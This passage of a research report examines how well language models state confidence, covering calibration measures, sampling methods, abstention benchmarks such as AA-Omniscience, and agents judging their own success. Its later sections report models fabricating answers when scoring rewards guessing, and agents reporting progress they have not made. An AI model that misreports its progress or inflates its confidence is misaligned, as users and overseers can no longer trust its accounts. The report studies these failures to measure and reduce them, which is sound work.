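where H is the share of right answers with confidence above a threshold, F is the share of wrong answers above it, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones clear the threshold, meta-d′ is about 1.09. If the two shares are equal, it is 0. They then divided it by a similar measure of performance on the task itself.

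A scale from 0 to 20 gave the best ratio for every model, but it improved only slightly on 0 to 100, raising the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 lowered GPT-5.2's ratio to 0.69, because the models' answers bunched near the top of the new range.

On the strangest scale, which ran from 3 to 38, the models chose multiples of five at least 58% of the time, though these make up only seven of the 36 whole numbers in the range. Between 9% and 21% of the answers fell well outside the range. The models had apparently carried over patterns from ordinary percentages.

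### Warning the model about overconfidence

A better prompt may help more than a better confidence scale. Hsiao, whose survey of log-probability access appears above, tested two additions to a prompt on ten hosted models. The models read a source document and a claim, decided whether the document supported the claim, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. The test used 2,700 examples from nine collections, with material including news summaries, meeting transcripts and answers to expert questions.

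The basic prompt already explained what each band of numbers meant. The first addition was a warning that began "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and included an instruction to look for reasons the model might be wrong. The second was an instruction to argue that the claim was supported, then that it was not, before deciding. The whole process still took one call. The table gives the calibration error of the five newer models in percentage points, calculated over groups with equal numbers of answers.

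| Model | Basic prompt | With warning | With warning and both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1 | 11.9 | 11.2 |

The full prompt lowered calibration error for all ten models, but nearly all of the improvement came from the warning. Adding the two arguments made calibration significantly worse for both GPT models and had no significant effect on the others. For some models, the arguments did spread the stated confidences over more of the scale.

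The full prompt also changed the models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy in judging supported and unsupported claims. It fell by an average of 1.8 percentage points for the five older models and rose by an average of 0.7 points for the five newer ones.

A general warning contains no information about the specific claim being judged. The simplest explanation of the result is that the warning lowered confidence on all claims, which helps whenever a model is overconfident. The same warning could worsen calibration on easy questions, where models are often already underconfident. Hsiao's warning also included a task-specific detail, that the models were especially overconfident when answering "False".

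The models in this experiment judged texts they were given rather than recalling facts or solving problems, so a warning may not reduce calibration error as much on trivia or mathematics. A warning is easy to try, however, and a user with a few hundred graded answers can measure its effect.

### What the stated number tracks

A more basic doubt is that stated confidence may not be an estimate of correctness at all. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two stages. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence, without being told about the second stage. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to send it to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know".

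In four models that answer without a reasoning stage, among them GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, stated confidence predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 with a ten-step scale of labeled categories and 0.20 with a numerical scale. Log-probabilities predicted both outcomes about equally well (a median difference of 0.02) and separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Stated confidence showed the same pattern in four reasoning models, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

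If a model withholds an answer whenever its confidence falls below some cutoff, its confidence will predict that choice very well, even if it is an honest but noisy estimate of correctness. To test this harmless explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that log-probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold the answer, but was nearly useless for predicting whether the answer was right.

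When a model states 90% confidence in two answers, this may mainly indicate that it would give the same answers if asked again. That could help a developer predict how a system will behave, but it is a weaker basis for deciding which answers to trust.

### Asking the same question repeatedly

Sampling consistency doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a number, but each repeat of the question has to start a new conversation, and the replies have to be able to vary. At a temperature of 0 they would be nearly identical, so their agreement would be little evidence of confidence. Where users can't set the temperature, as with OpenAI's reasoning models, the amount of variation depends on the provider's settings.

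Xiong and colleagues found that five sampled responses predicted GPT-3.5's errors much better than a single stated confidence did. AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.93 on GSM8K, but only from 0.52 to 0.66 on professional law questions. Across five datasets, average AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.73 and ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.19.

The two studies mostly agree, although this result looks like the opposite of what Tian and colleagues found. Xiong and colleagues also asked for several guesses in a single call, which gave an ECE of 0.18, about as good as five samples with a fifth of the calls. However, the AUROC was only 0.65. For these older models, a well-designed single prompt got the general level of confidence about right, but repeated sampling was better at identifying wrong answers.

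Compute grows in proportion to the number of samples, while each additional sample helps less. Xiong and colleagues tested up to 13 samples and saw little improvement from the last few. With a reasoning model, each extra sample requires another full round of reasoning.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting matching answers is easy when they are numbers or option letters. With sentences, the user has to compare meanings instead. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a measure called semantic entropy, which takes three steps:

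1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A small language model trained to recognize implication makes the comparisons.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' probabilities.

In their illustration, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers and 0.33 if the first two are grouped together. The lower value better reflects how little doubt there is about the answer.

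The original method gets the probabilities of the groups from token probabilities. Without those, a user can put each group's share of the samples in their place. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one. The entropy is then

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms. Other splits show how entropy differs from the share of the top answer.

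| Split of ten answers | Share of top answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The even split has lower entropy than the first split with seven matching answers, although its top answer has much less support. Entropy measures only how scattered the answers are, so it must be converted to a probability of being right before it can be used to calculate an ECE. The share of answers that match the most common one is often a more natural measure of whether to trust that answer.

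Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of how often the model would give a particular answer. If seven of ten agree, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.93. Even if all ten agree, the interval extends down to 0.69. With 70 matches in 100 samples, it narrows to between 0.60 and 0.79, but few users would pay for 100 calls per question. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough to rank questions by uncertainty, which requires less precision than estimating a probability.

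Grouping takes extra computation and can introduce errors. Ten answers form 45 pairs, though the software can skip most of them by comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 short answers by hand and found that their grouping was right 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on another. A longer answer may agree with one group on the date and another on the place, and Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) point out in *Probabilities Are All You Need* that a single sentence can belong to more than one group.

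Nguyen and colleagues also found semantic entropy to be a fairly weak guide to errors. With ten samples, its AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 across five older open-weight models on trivia and science questions. The log-probability of the most likely answer did better in every case. However, Nguyen and colleagues drew the samples with a method that pushes a model towards varied answers, which may have put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. A measure based on how similar ordinary random samples were to one another beat semantic entropy in nine cases out of ten.

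Long answers call for a different approach, because two biographies of the same person will never match as wholes. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a 2026 framework for detecting fabricated content, includes a module that looks for unusual words instead. It pools the answer with several sampled alternatives and estimates the probability of each word as

(count + 1) / (total words + number of different words).

Suppose the pool has 600 words, 200 of them different, and the answer names Vienna as a birthplace. If none of five samples mentions Vienna, the word's probability is 2/800, or 0.0025. If each sample mentions it once, the probability is 7/800, or 0.0088. Low-probability words show where the answer should be checked. The module also adds the counts of words with very similar meanings. The method takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it would flag a correct detail that appeared in only one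 version, and it could fail to detect a missing "not".

### Which errors repeated sampling catches

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) state in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that their method targets only false answers that are also arbitrary, which they call confabulations. If a model has no firm information about a person's date of birth, for example, it may give a different date each time it is asked, and the method can detect the confabulation from this disagreement.

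An error that the model has learned firmly produces little disagreement between repeated samples. If a model gives the same wrong answer with a probability of 0.95, there is a 60% chance that ten samples will all give that answer. A correct answer that the model gives only 55% of the time, however, will look doubtful.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that semantic entropy consistently outperformed token-level measures in work by Farquhar and colleagues, and suggests using it as a safety gate in clinical workflows. Such a gate would stop arbitrary answers but let through an outdated dose that the model repeats every time. Yax and colleagues found this kind of repeated error on medical questions, where a small model reliably chose the same wrong option.

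Unstable errors are common enough to be worth catching, even in the strongest models. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark of 544 elementary questions, arranged in families of four closely related variants. Some include images, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading providers on these questions. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that required them to be right consistently across a whole family.

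Some drop is unavoidable. A model that is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time, if its failures are independent. But the same five models got at least one right answer in every family, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether. Across all 18 models, the gap between this lenient score and the strict one ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

Repeated sampling would expose a model that counts the mugs correctly on only some attempts, but not one that fails a particular variant every time while solving the other three. Rewording the question might expose that second kind of failure, and Xiong and colleagues also tested this method. On GPT-3.5, five paraphrases gave an average AUROC of 0.69, slightly below the 0.73 from repeating the same prompt five times. That result covers all kinds of error, so paraphrasing could still be better at detecting errors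 that depend on wording.

Humanity's First Exam doesn't measure confidence, so it can't show whether the models' stated confidence would have been lower on the questions they got wrong. Its questions are also not a random sample of easy ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the results are less informative about text.

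### Combining the two signals

Someone who already draws several samples can also ask the model to state its confidence in each one. Xiong and colleagues tested weighting each sample by its stated confidence. The confidence in an answer is then the sum of the stated confidences of the samples that gave it, divided by the sum for all samples.

Suppose a model answers "12" in three samples, each with 60% stated confidence, and "15" in two samples, each with 95%. Counting the samples gives "12" a confidence of 0.6. Weighting each sample by its stated confidence lowers that to 180/370, or 0.49, and "15" becomes the top answer. Whether this improves the estimate depends on how well the model's stated confidence predicts correctness.

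For GPT-4, weighting gave a higher AUROC than counting on five of six datasets. On the sixth, GSM8K, weighting lowered AUROC from 0.84 to 0.41, which is worse than chance, and this made the two methods' averages equal at 0.67. A third method had the model rank several guesses in each sample, then fitted probabilities to the rankings. It separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the other two (average AUROC 0.68), but its average ECE was lower, at 0.07 against 0.12 for counting. Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison on current models.

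### Training an outside predictor

A user with many graded answers can train a separate model to estimate, from the question and answer, the probability that the answer is right. In 2024, Dennis Ulmer and colleagues proposed a method of this kind that works from generated text alone. After training, it needs only one call to the hosted model and one run of the much smaller predictor per question.

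In principle, training a predictor on graded answers is the only approach that can catch an error the hosted model makes repeatedly. If the model always gets a certain type of tax question wrong, the predictor can learn from the grades to assign low confidence to that type of question, even when the model's answers are consistent.

Kuhn and colleagues note that trained predictors need labels for each task and seem to be unreliable on data unlike what they were trained on. They cite the uneven results of Anthropic's P(IK), which could use the network's internal activity. A predictor that sees only text lacks that information.

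A predictor may also learn only which questions are hard, like the estimate that Xia and colleagues simulated. Testing it on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same questions would show whether it has.

### Correcting the numbers with graded answers

With fewer graded answers, it makes more sense to correct an existing confidence figure than to train a new predictor. Tian and colleagues tested two corrections. The first was a version of temperature scaling, which for a single confidence p amounts to

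corrected confidence = p^β / (p^β + (1 − p)^β),

with β chosen to fit the graded answers. If β is 0.5, a stated confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.60 becomes 0.55. For GPT-4's single guesses, this kind of correction cut ECE from 0.201 to 0.084 on science questions and from 0.350 to 0.156 on common misconceptions. On trivia, where there was little to correct, ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.038.

The formula leaves a confidence of exactly 1 unchanged, whatever the value of β. This limitation matters for newer models because the formula cannot adjust the confidence of answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, marks "100".

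The second correction avoids this problem. Tian and colleagues had the models choose from phrases such as "Almost certain" and "Likely", then assigned each phrase a probability based on how often graded answers with that phrase were correct. They compared these probabilities with the ones 123 survey respondents had assigned to the same phrases. Using the graded answers instead of the survey lowered GPT-4's ECE from 0.148 to 0.028 on science and from 0.241 to 0.082 on misconceptions, but barely changed it on trivia.

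Histogram binning does the same with numbers, replacing each stated confidence with the model's observed accuracy at that value. This is easier when the stated values cluster on round numbers, because a user of GPT-5.2 needs to know the accuracy for only a handful of them. On questions like those of Dai and Wang, GPT-5.2's "95" would become 85%, and Gemini's "100" would become 79%.

The number of graded answers needed depends on the precision required. Out of 100 answers, GPT-5.2 would state a confidence of "95" on about 42. If 36 of those were right, the true accuracy could be roughly 70% to 95%, a range too wide for setting a careful threshold. With 1,000 graded answers, the range would be about 81% to 88%. Accuracy at less common confidence values would still be uncertain, so it may be best to merge those values into wider groups.

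Neither correction helps tell right answers from wrong ones, and both depend on the prompt and the type of question. For example, adding Hsiao's warning to the prompt would change the accuracy that a stated "95" corresponds to and require a new set of graded answers.

The table compares the text-based methods with token probability, for which users depend on the provider.

| Method | What it requires | Calls per question | Known weakness |
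|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Log-probabilities from the provider | 1 | Covers one wording and one line of reasoning |
| Stated confidence | Text | 1, or 2 if asked afterwards | Clusters on a few high round numbers |
| Several guesses, each with a probability | Text | 1 | Evidence comes mainly from 2023 models |
| Warning about overconfidence | Text | 1 | May cause underconfidence on easy questions |
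| Sampling consistency | Text that varies between calls | About 5 to 20 | Misses repeated errors; imprecise with few samples |
| Semantic entropy | The same, plus a model to group answers | About 5 to 20 | Misses repeated errors; not a probability |
| Samples weighted by stated confidence | Text that varies between calls | About 5 | Can do worse than chance when stated confidence misleads |
| Outside predictor | Many graded answers | 1 | Unreliable on new kinds of question |
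| Correction with graded answers | A confidence figure and some graded answers | None extra | Cannot separate answers with the same confidence |

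## What do tests that allow "I don't know" measure?

All the methods above attach a confidence figure to an answer. Other tests let a model decline to answer when it is unsure, and count how often it does. These tests have covered GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, which still seem to lack independent calibration figures. A single abstention rate is a poor substitute for those figures, because it depends on how much confidence the model requires before answering as well as on how confident it is.

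### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring is a major reason models still make things up. They compare models to students taking an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers, where guessing can only help. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness creates the same incentive to guess.

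Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a fabrication.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why even a calibrated model makes errors. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model that hasn't learned the date can at best give each date a probability of about 1/365. Those probabilities are accurate, but whichever date the model writes is almost certainly wrong. They prove a more general version of this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text poorly and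 be badly calibrated in the paper's sense.

Post-training could teach a model to abstain in such cases, but according to the incentive argument, benchmark scores discourage developers from doing so. The paper does not test experimentally whether new scoring rules would change how developers train. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) does show that models respond to rewards for abstaining. In its experiments, models received credit for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, and adjusting the credit traded accuracy against fewer wrong answers. Moderate credit cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Developers can therefore train models to abstain regardless of what public benchmarks reward, much as they can train them to state calibrated confidence.

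### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)λ,

which is positive only when p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, a test should therefore set the penalty to

λ = t / (1 − t).

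With this penalty, the average gain from answering is (p − t) / (1 − t), which is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any guess with a chance of being right raises the average score.

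Partial credit for abstaining works the same way. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being correct is above 75%.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is given 100 questions and has a confidence of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on 20 questions each. If it answered them all, it would get 18, 14, 10, 6 and 2 right in the five groups. The table shows the effect of having it answer only when its confidence is above a given threshold.

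| Answers above | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Right − wrong | Right − 3 × wrong | Wrong / (wrong + abstains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 48 | 32 | 20 | 16 | −48 | 62% |
| 0.4 | 42 | 18 | 40 | 24 | −12 | 31% |
| 0.6 | 32 | 8 | 60 | 24 | 8 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 18 | 2 | 80 | 16 | 12 | 2% |

Accuracy is highest when the model answers every question. The number of right answers minus wrong ones is highest when the model answers only if its confidence is above roughly 50%. If each wrong answer loses three points, the best policy is to answer only when its confidence is 90%. The model's knowledge and calibration are the same in every row.

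A score can also count abstentions and still encourage guessing. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a 2024 test of short factual questions, reports an F-score that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For R right answers among A attempts at N questions, it is

F = 2R / (N + A).

One more attempt adds 2p on average to the numerator of this fraction and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F whenever p is greater than F/2. F cannot exceed 1, so this threshold is at most 50%, and it is lower for a weak model. In the table, F is highest (0.53) in the second row, where the model answers even at 30% confidence.

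### How AA-Omniscience works

The main current source of abstention figures is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and social sciences, and science and engineering. A system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out any that were easy or ambiguous. Each has a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of a type of coal coke or the county where a disputed farm lay.

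Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. The prompt asks them to say when they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the right value is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

The grading treats a useful hedge as an abstention. In one of the grader's examples, a model answers that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but gives two possible names, one of them right. The grader has to mark this answer as not attempted, although it narrows the possibilities to two people.

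With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the benchmark's main measures are

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The index, now called the net score, sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, so answering improves a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% confident. The prompt doesn't include the penalty or this threshold. Abstaining is better than a wrong answer under any penalty above zero, so a model could follow the instruction perfectly and still choose almost any threshold.

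When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. This result provides some information about calibration, because a calibrated model that answered only when it was more than 50% confident would, on average, score above zero. The 33 models below zero were either overconfident or willing to answer at lower confidence, and the index cannot distinguish the two.

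### How the hallucination rate can mislead

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those where it said "I don't know". It is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong.

If model A gets 60 questions right and 30 wrong and abstains on 10, its hallucination rate is 30/40, or 75%. If model B gets 30 right and 30 wrong and abstains on 40, its rate is 30/70, or 43%. Both gave 30 wrong answers, but A gave twice as many right ones. A could match B's lower rate by abstaining on half of the questions it got right.

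The launch results showed a similar pattern. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, and GPT-5 at high effort had 81%. But Haiku was right on only 16% of questions and GPT-5 on 39%. Leaving aside partially correct answers, these figures imply that about 58% of Haiku's answers and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong. Haiku guessed far less often, but the answers it gave were no more likely to be right.

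Very small models can also do well on this measure. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on a September 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis. A model that small probably knows few of the answers, and it can reach 1% only by declining to answer nearly all the questions it would get wrong.

Other tests use the term "hallucination rate" for different measures. The launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's rate as 4.2%, and OpenAI changed this to 2% within hours, according to Fortune (2026). The model's rate on AA-Omniscience was 51%.

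### Results for current models

Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of the benchmark in October 2026. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected some of the rest and added new ones. It now uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

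The September figures below are from version 1, and the December figures are from version 1.1. The November figure is probably from version 1.1, and the late-October figures could be from either.

| Model and effort setting | Date (2026) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | September | – | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | September | 65.4% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September | 67.2% | 72.6% |
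| GPT-6 Astra (max) | September | – | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Late October | – | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Late October | – | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Late October | – | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | November | – | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Early December | 79% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | Early December | – | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Early December | – | 4% |

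The September figures for the Claude models come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and those for the OpenAI models from a September 2026 article by the same company. The October and November figures come from its articles *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, and the December figures from its leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The rate for Fable 5.2 follows from its net score of 67, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong.

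The gap between Google's models and the others is too large to come from the new version. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. The rise from 51% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra may reflect the new questions and grader rather than more guessing. Effort may matter too. Gemini 4 Carbon had 11% at high effort in October and 4% at medium effort in December, but the version could also have changed between those tests.

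Some scores also reflect answers from more than one model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 had fallen back to an older model, Opus 4.8, on 9% of the questions. The leaderboard entries for Fable 5.2 also have a "fallback" label.

Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was nine points higher than Fable 5's, but its index stayed at about 43. It got 1.8% more of the questions right and, calculated from the published rates, 1.8% more wrong. We would expect this if the newer model had simply answered a few more questions on which it had a 50% chance of being right.

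Artificial Analysis also uses the results in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of that index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate contributes 5%. Including abstention in a prominent ranking is close to what Kalai and colleagues called for, but this formula can reward a model for withholding answers it knows. If Fable 5.2 declined one in every hundred questions, all of them questions it now gets right, its accuracy would fall from 79% to 78%, which would lower its index score by 0.10 points. Its hallucination rate would fall from about 57% to 55%, which would raise the score by 0.13, for a small net gain.

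### What one abstention rate leaves out

The calibrated model's hallucination rate in the earlier table ranged from 2% to 100%, depending only on its threshold. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% rate therefore shows that it rarely guesses when it would be wrong, but not whether the answers it marks as 70% confident are right 70% of the time. A model could decline at exactly the right moments and still write "99%" after every answer.

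An earlier pair of Google models suggests that a model can decline to answer far more often without becoming noticeably better at stating doubt. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined far more often than Gemini 3 Pro on one test. Its hallucination rate there was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. But on Humanity's Last Exam, both models' calibration errors were only three or four points lower than if they had always claimed certainty. The two tests use different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

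Abstention figures are more informative alongside accuracy. Together they give the number of wrong answers, and so the share of the model's attempted answers that are correct. That share is an average, so users can't tell from it which answers to check.

### The cost of abstaining too much

When a model declines a question, the user has to look up the answer, ask someone else or do without. Whether declining is better than guessing depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

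Take Fable 5.2, with 79 right and 12 wrong answers per hundred questions, and a hypothetical cautious model with 60 right answers and a hallucination rate of 4%, which means 1.6 wrong ones. (Argon's own accuracy can be no higher than about 66%, because otherwise its net score would be among the top three, which all belong to Fable 5.2.)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
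|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 58 |
| 3 | 75% | 43 | 55 |
| 9 | 90% | −29 | 46 |

Fable 5.2 is the better choice until the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 1.8 times the credit for a right one. Someone collecting ideas to check later would want its extra 19 right answers, while someone looking up a drug dose would probably prefer the cautious model. Kalai and colleagues make the general point that when a test doesn't state its threshold, only a model that is always right can be best for everyone.

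Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty, which would lower the threshold to one third. They also see a use for models that have little knowledge but readily abstain. Such a model could pass the questions it can't answer to a search tool, and abstaining would then add only some time and expense.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which tests should penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want to add penalties to mainstream benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software. Artificial Analysis (2025) takes a narrower view. It holds that models should never make up facts, but that in coding an attempt can be useful even if it might fail. The claim about coding seems right when a user can run tests and easily discard a failed fix, but it is less persuasive when nobody would notice the failure until the software was in use.

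### Do models adjust when told the penalty?

The comparison above assumes that neither model changes its behavior when the penalty changes. A model that adjusted its behavior well could serve both users. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the rule in each question, for example by asking for an answer only above 75% confidence and explaining that a mistake loses 3 points. They use the term "behavioral calibration" for the ability to follow such a rule correctly at every threshold, and leave open whether existing models have it. They credit Wu and colleagues (2025) with earlier prompts that stated penalties.

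General instructions to abstain often have too little effect. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. More than a year later, GPT-5.6 Sol still gave wrong answers to 92% of the AA-Omniscience questions it didn't answer correctly, even though it had been told in the prompt that admitting ignorance was better.

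Neither case tests a numerical penalty, which might work better because it gives the model a threshold for answering. Hsiao's warning about overconfidence shows that a few sentences in a prompt can lower stated confidence. But a model has to decline the specific answers that fall below the threshold it was given, not just decline more often as the penalty rises.

Outsiders can test this on any hosted model by asking the same questions under several stated thresholds and checking the accuracy of the answers that disappear as the threshold rises. In the earlier table, the calibrated model drops 20 answers when its threshold goes from 0.6 to 0.8. Of these, 14 (70%) were right, which is between the two thresholds, as it should be. If only 40% had been right, the model would have been overconfident in that range. If the dropped answers were as accurate as the ones it kept, the model would be choosing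 which questions to decline more or less at random.

Running this test at enough thresholds recovers much of what a reliability diagram shows, without asking for a confidence figure or needing log-probabilities. However, it requires many questions and a full run for each threshold. If 5% of answers disappear between two thresholds on a 3,000-question test, their accuracy is estimated from 150 answers and is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. Some answers will also appear or disappear by chance, so an evaluator would have to repeat each run to distinguish those changes from responses to the penalty.

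## Can agents judge whether they have completed a task?

Most of the tests above ask a model for one answer to one question. Models now also work as agents. An agent takes an action, such as editing a file or clicking a button, then reads the result and chooses its next action, and it may continue for dozens of steps. In studies from late 2025 and 2026, agents nearly always overestimated their success. Reviewing finished work made some agents better calibrated, but it did little for agents that could reread code but not run it.

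### What an agent's confidence can refer to

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its payment software. Step confidence is the probability that the next action is right, for example that an edit changes the intended line. Task confidence is the probability that the whole repair will work. Report confidence is the probability that the agent's final account of its work is true. An agent that fails to complete the repair can still report accurately, for example by writing "two tests still fail."

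Each kind of confidence needs its own measure. Task confidence is the simplest to grade because every run ends in success or failure, but even a run of fifty steps gives only one outcome. Confidence in individual steps is harder to grade because, as Hathidara (2026) points out in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, many routes can lead to a solution, so several actions may be right at the same moment. To grade an agent's report, someone has to compare its claims with the work the agent did.

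Hathidara also shows that a good score for task confidence can be misleading. He asked a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate its chance of eventual success at every step of household tasks, text games and online shopping. After the model was trained on the outcomes of recorded runs, its stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.85. But a formula that used only the step number and output length reached 0.79 to 0.86, presumably because failing runs tend to last longer.

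In a second experiment, which trained the model while it acted, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognize from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail. A stricter test compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step. Telling these apart remained much harder, and an agent needs this ability to notice that a run is going wrong.

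### Why step confidence does not add up to task confidence

If a task has n steps, all of them must be right, and errors are independent, the chance of success is the step accuracy p raised to the power n. For twenty steps at 99%,

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

To have a 99% chance of finishing a task with 20 independent steps, an agent must get each step right 99.95% of the time. Small calibration errors also compound across steps. If the agent states 99% confidence at each step but is right only 97% of the time, its implied chance of finishing is 82%, while the true chance is 54%.

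Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose an agent misreads the instructions in 1% of tasks and gets every step of those tasks wrong, but makes no other mistakes. Each step is right 99% of the time, and so is the whole task. With twenty steps at 99%, the chance that all are right can be between 80% and 99%, depending on how the errors cluster. Assuming independence gives a figure near the bottom of that range.

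If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, the effective error rate per step falls to 0.5% and the chance of completing the task successfully rises to about 90%.

Self-checking helps only if the check can reveal the error. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMonitor*, gave models household tasks in a simulator and asked them after each action whether they had made progress. In a task to wash and then eat bread, the agent picked up an eggplant and reported progress with 99% confidence, then ate the eggplant and reported progress with 96% confidence. The agent made the same mistake in both reports, so the second added no real evidence.

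When a model wrongly reported progress and at the same time revised its forecast of how much of the task it would complete, the forecast rose by an average of 31 percentage points, while its accuracy fell by 27. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) similarly describes how an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool, can "poison" the rest of a run and leave the agent highly confident in a wrong result. Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step is therefore a poor substitute for directly measuring its confidence in the whole task.

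### Judging a single click

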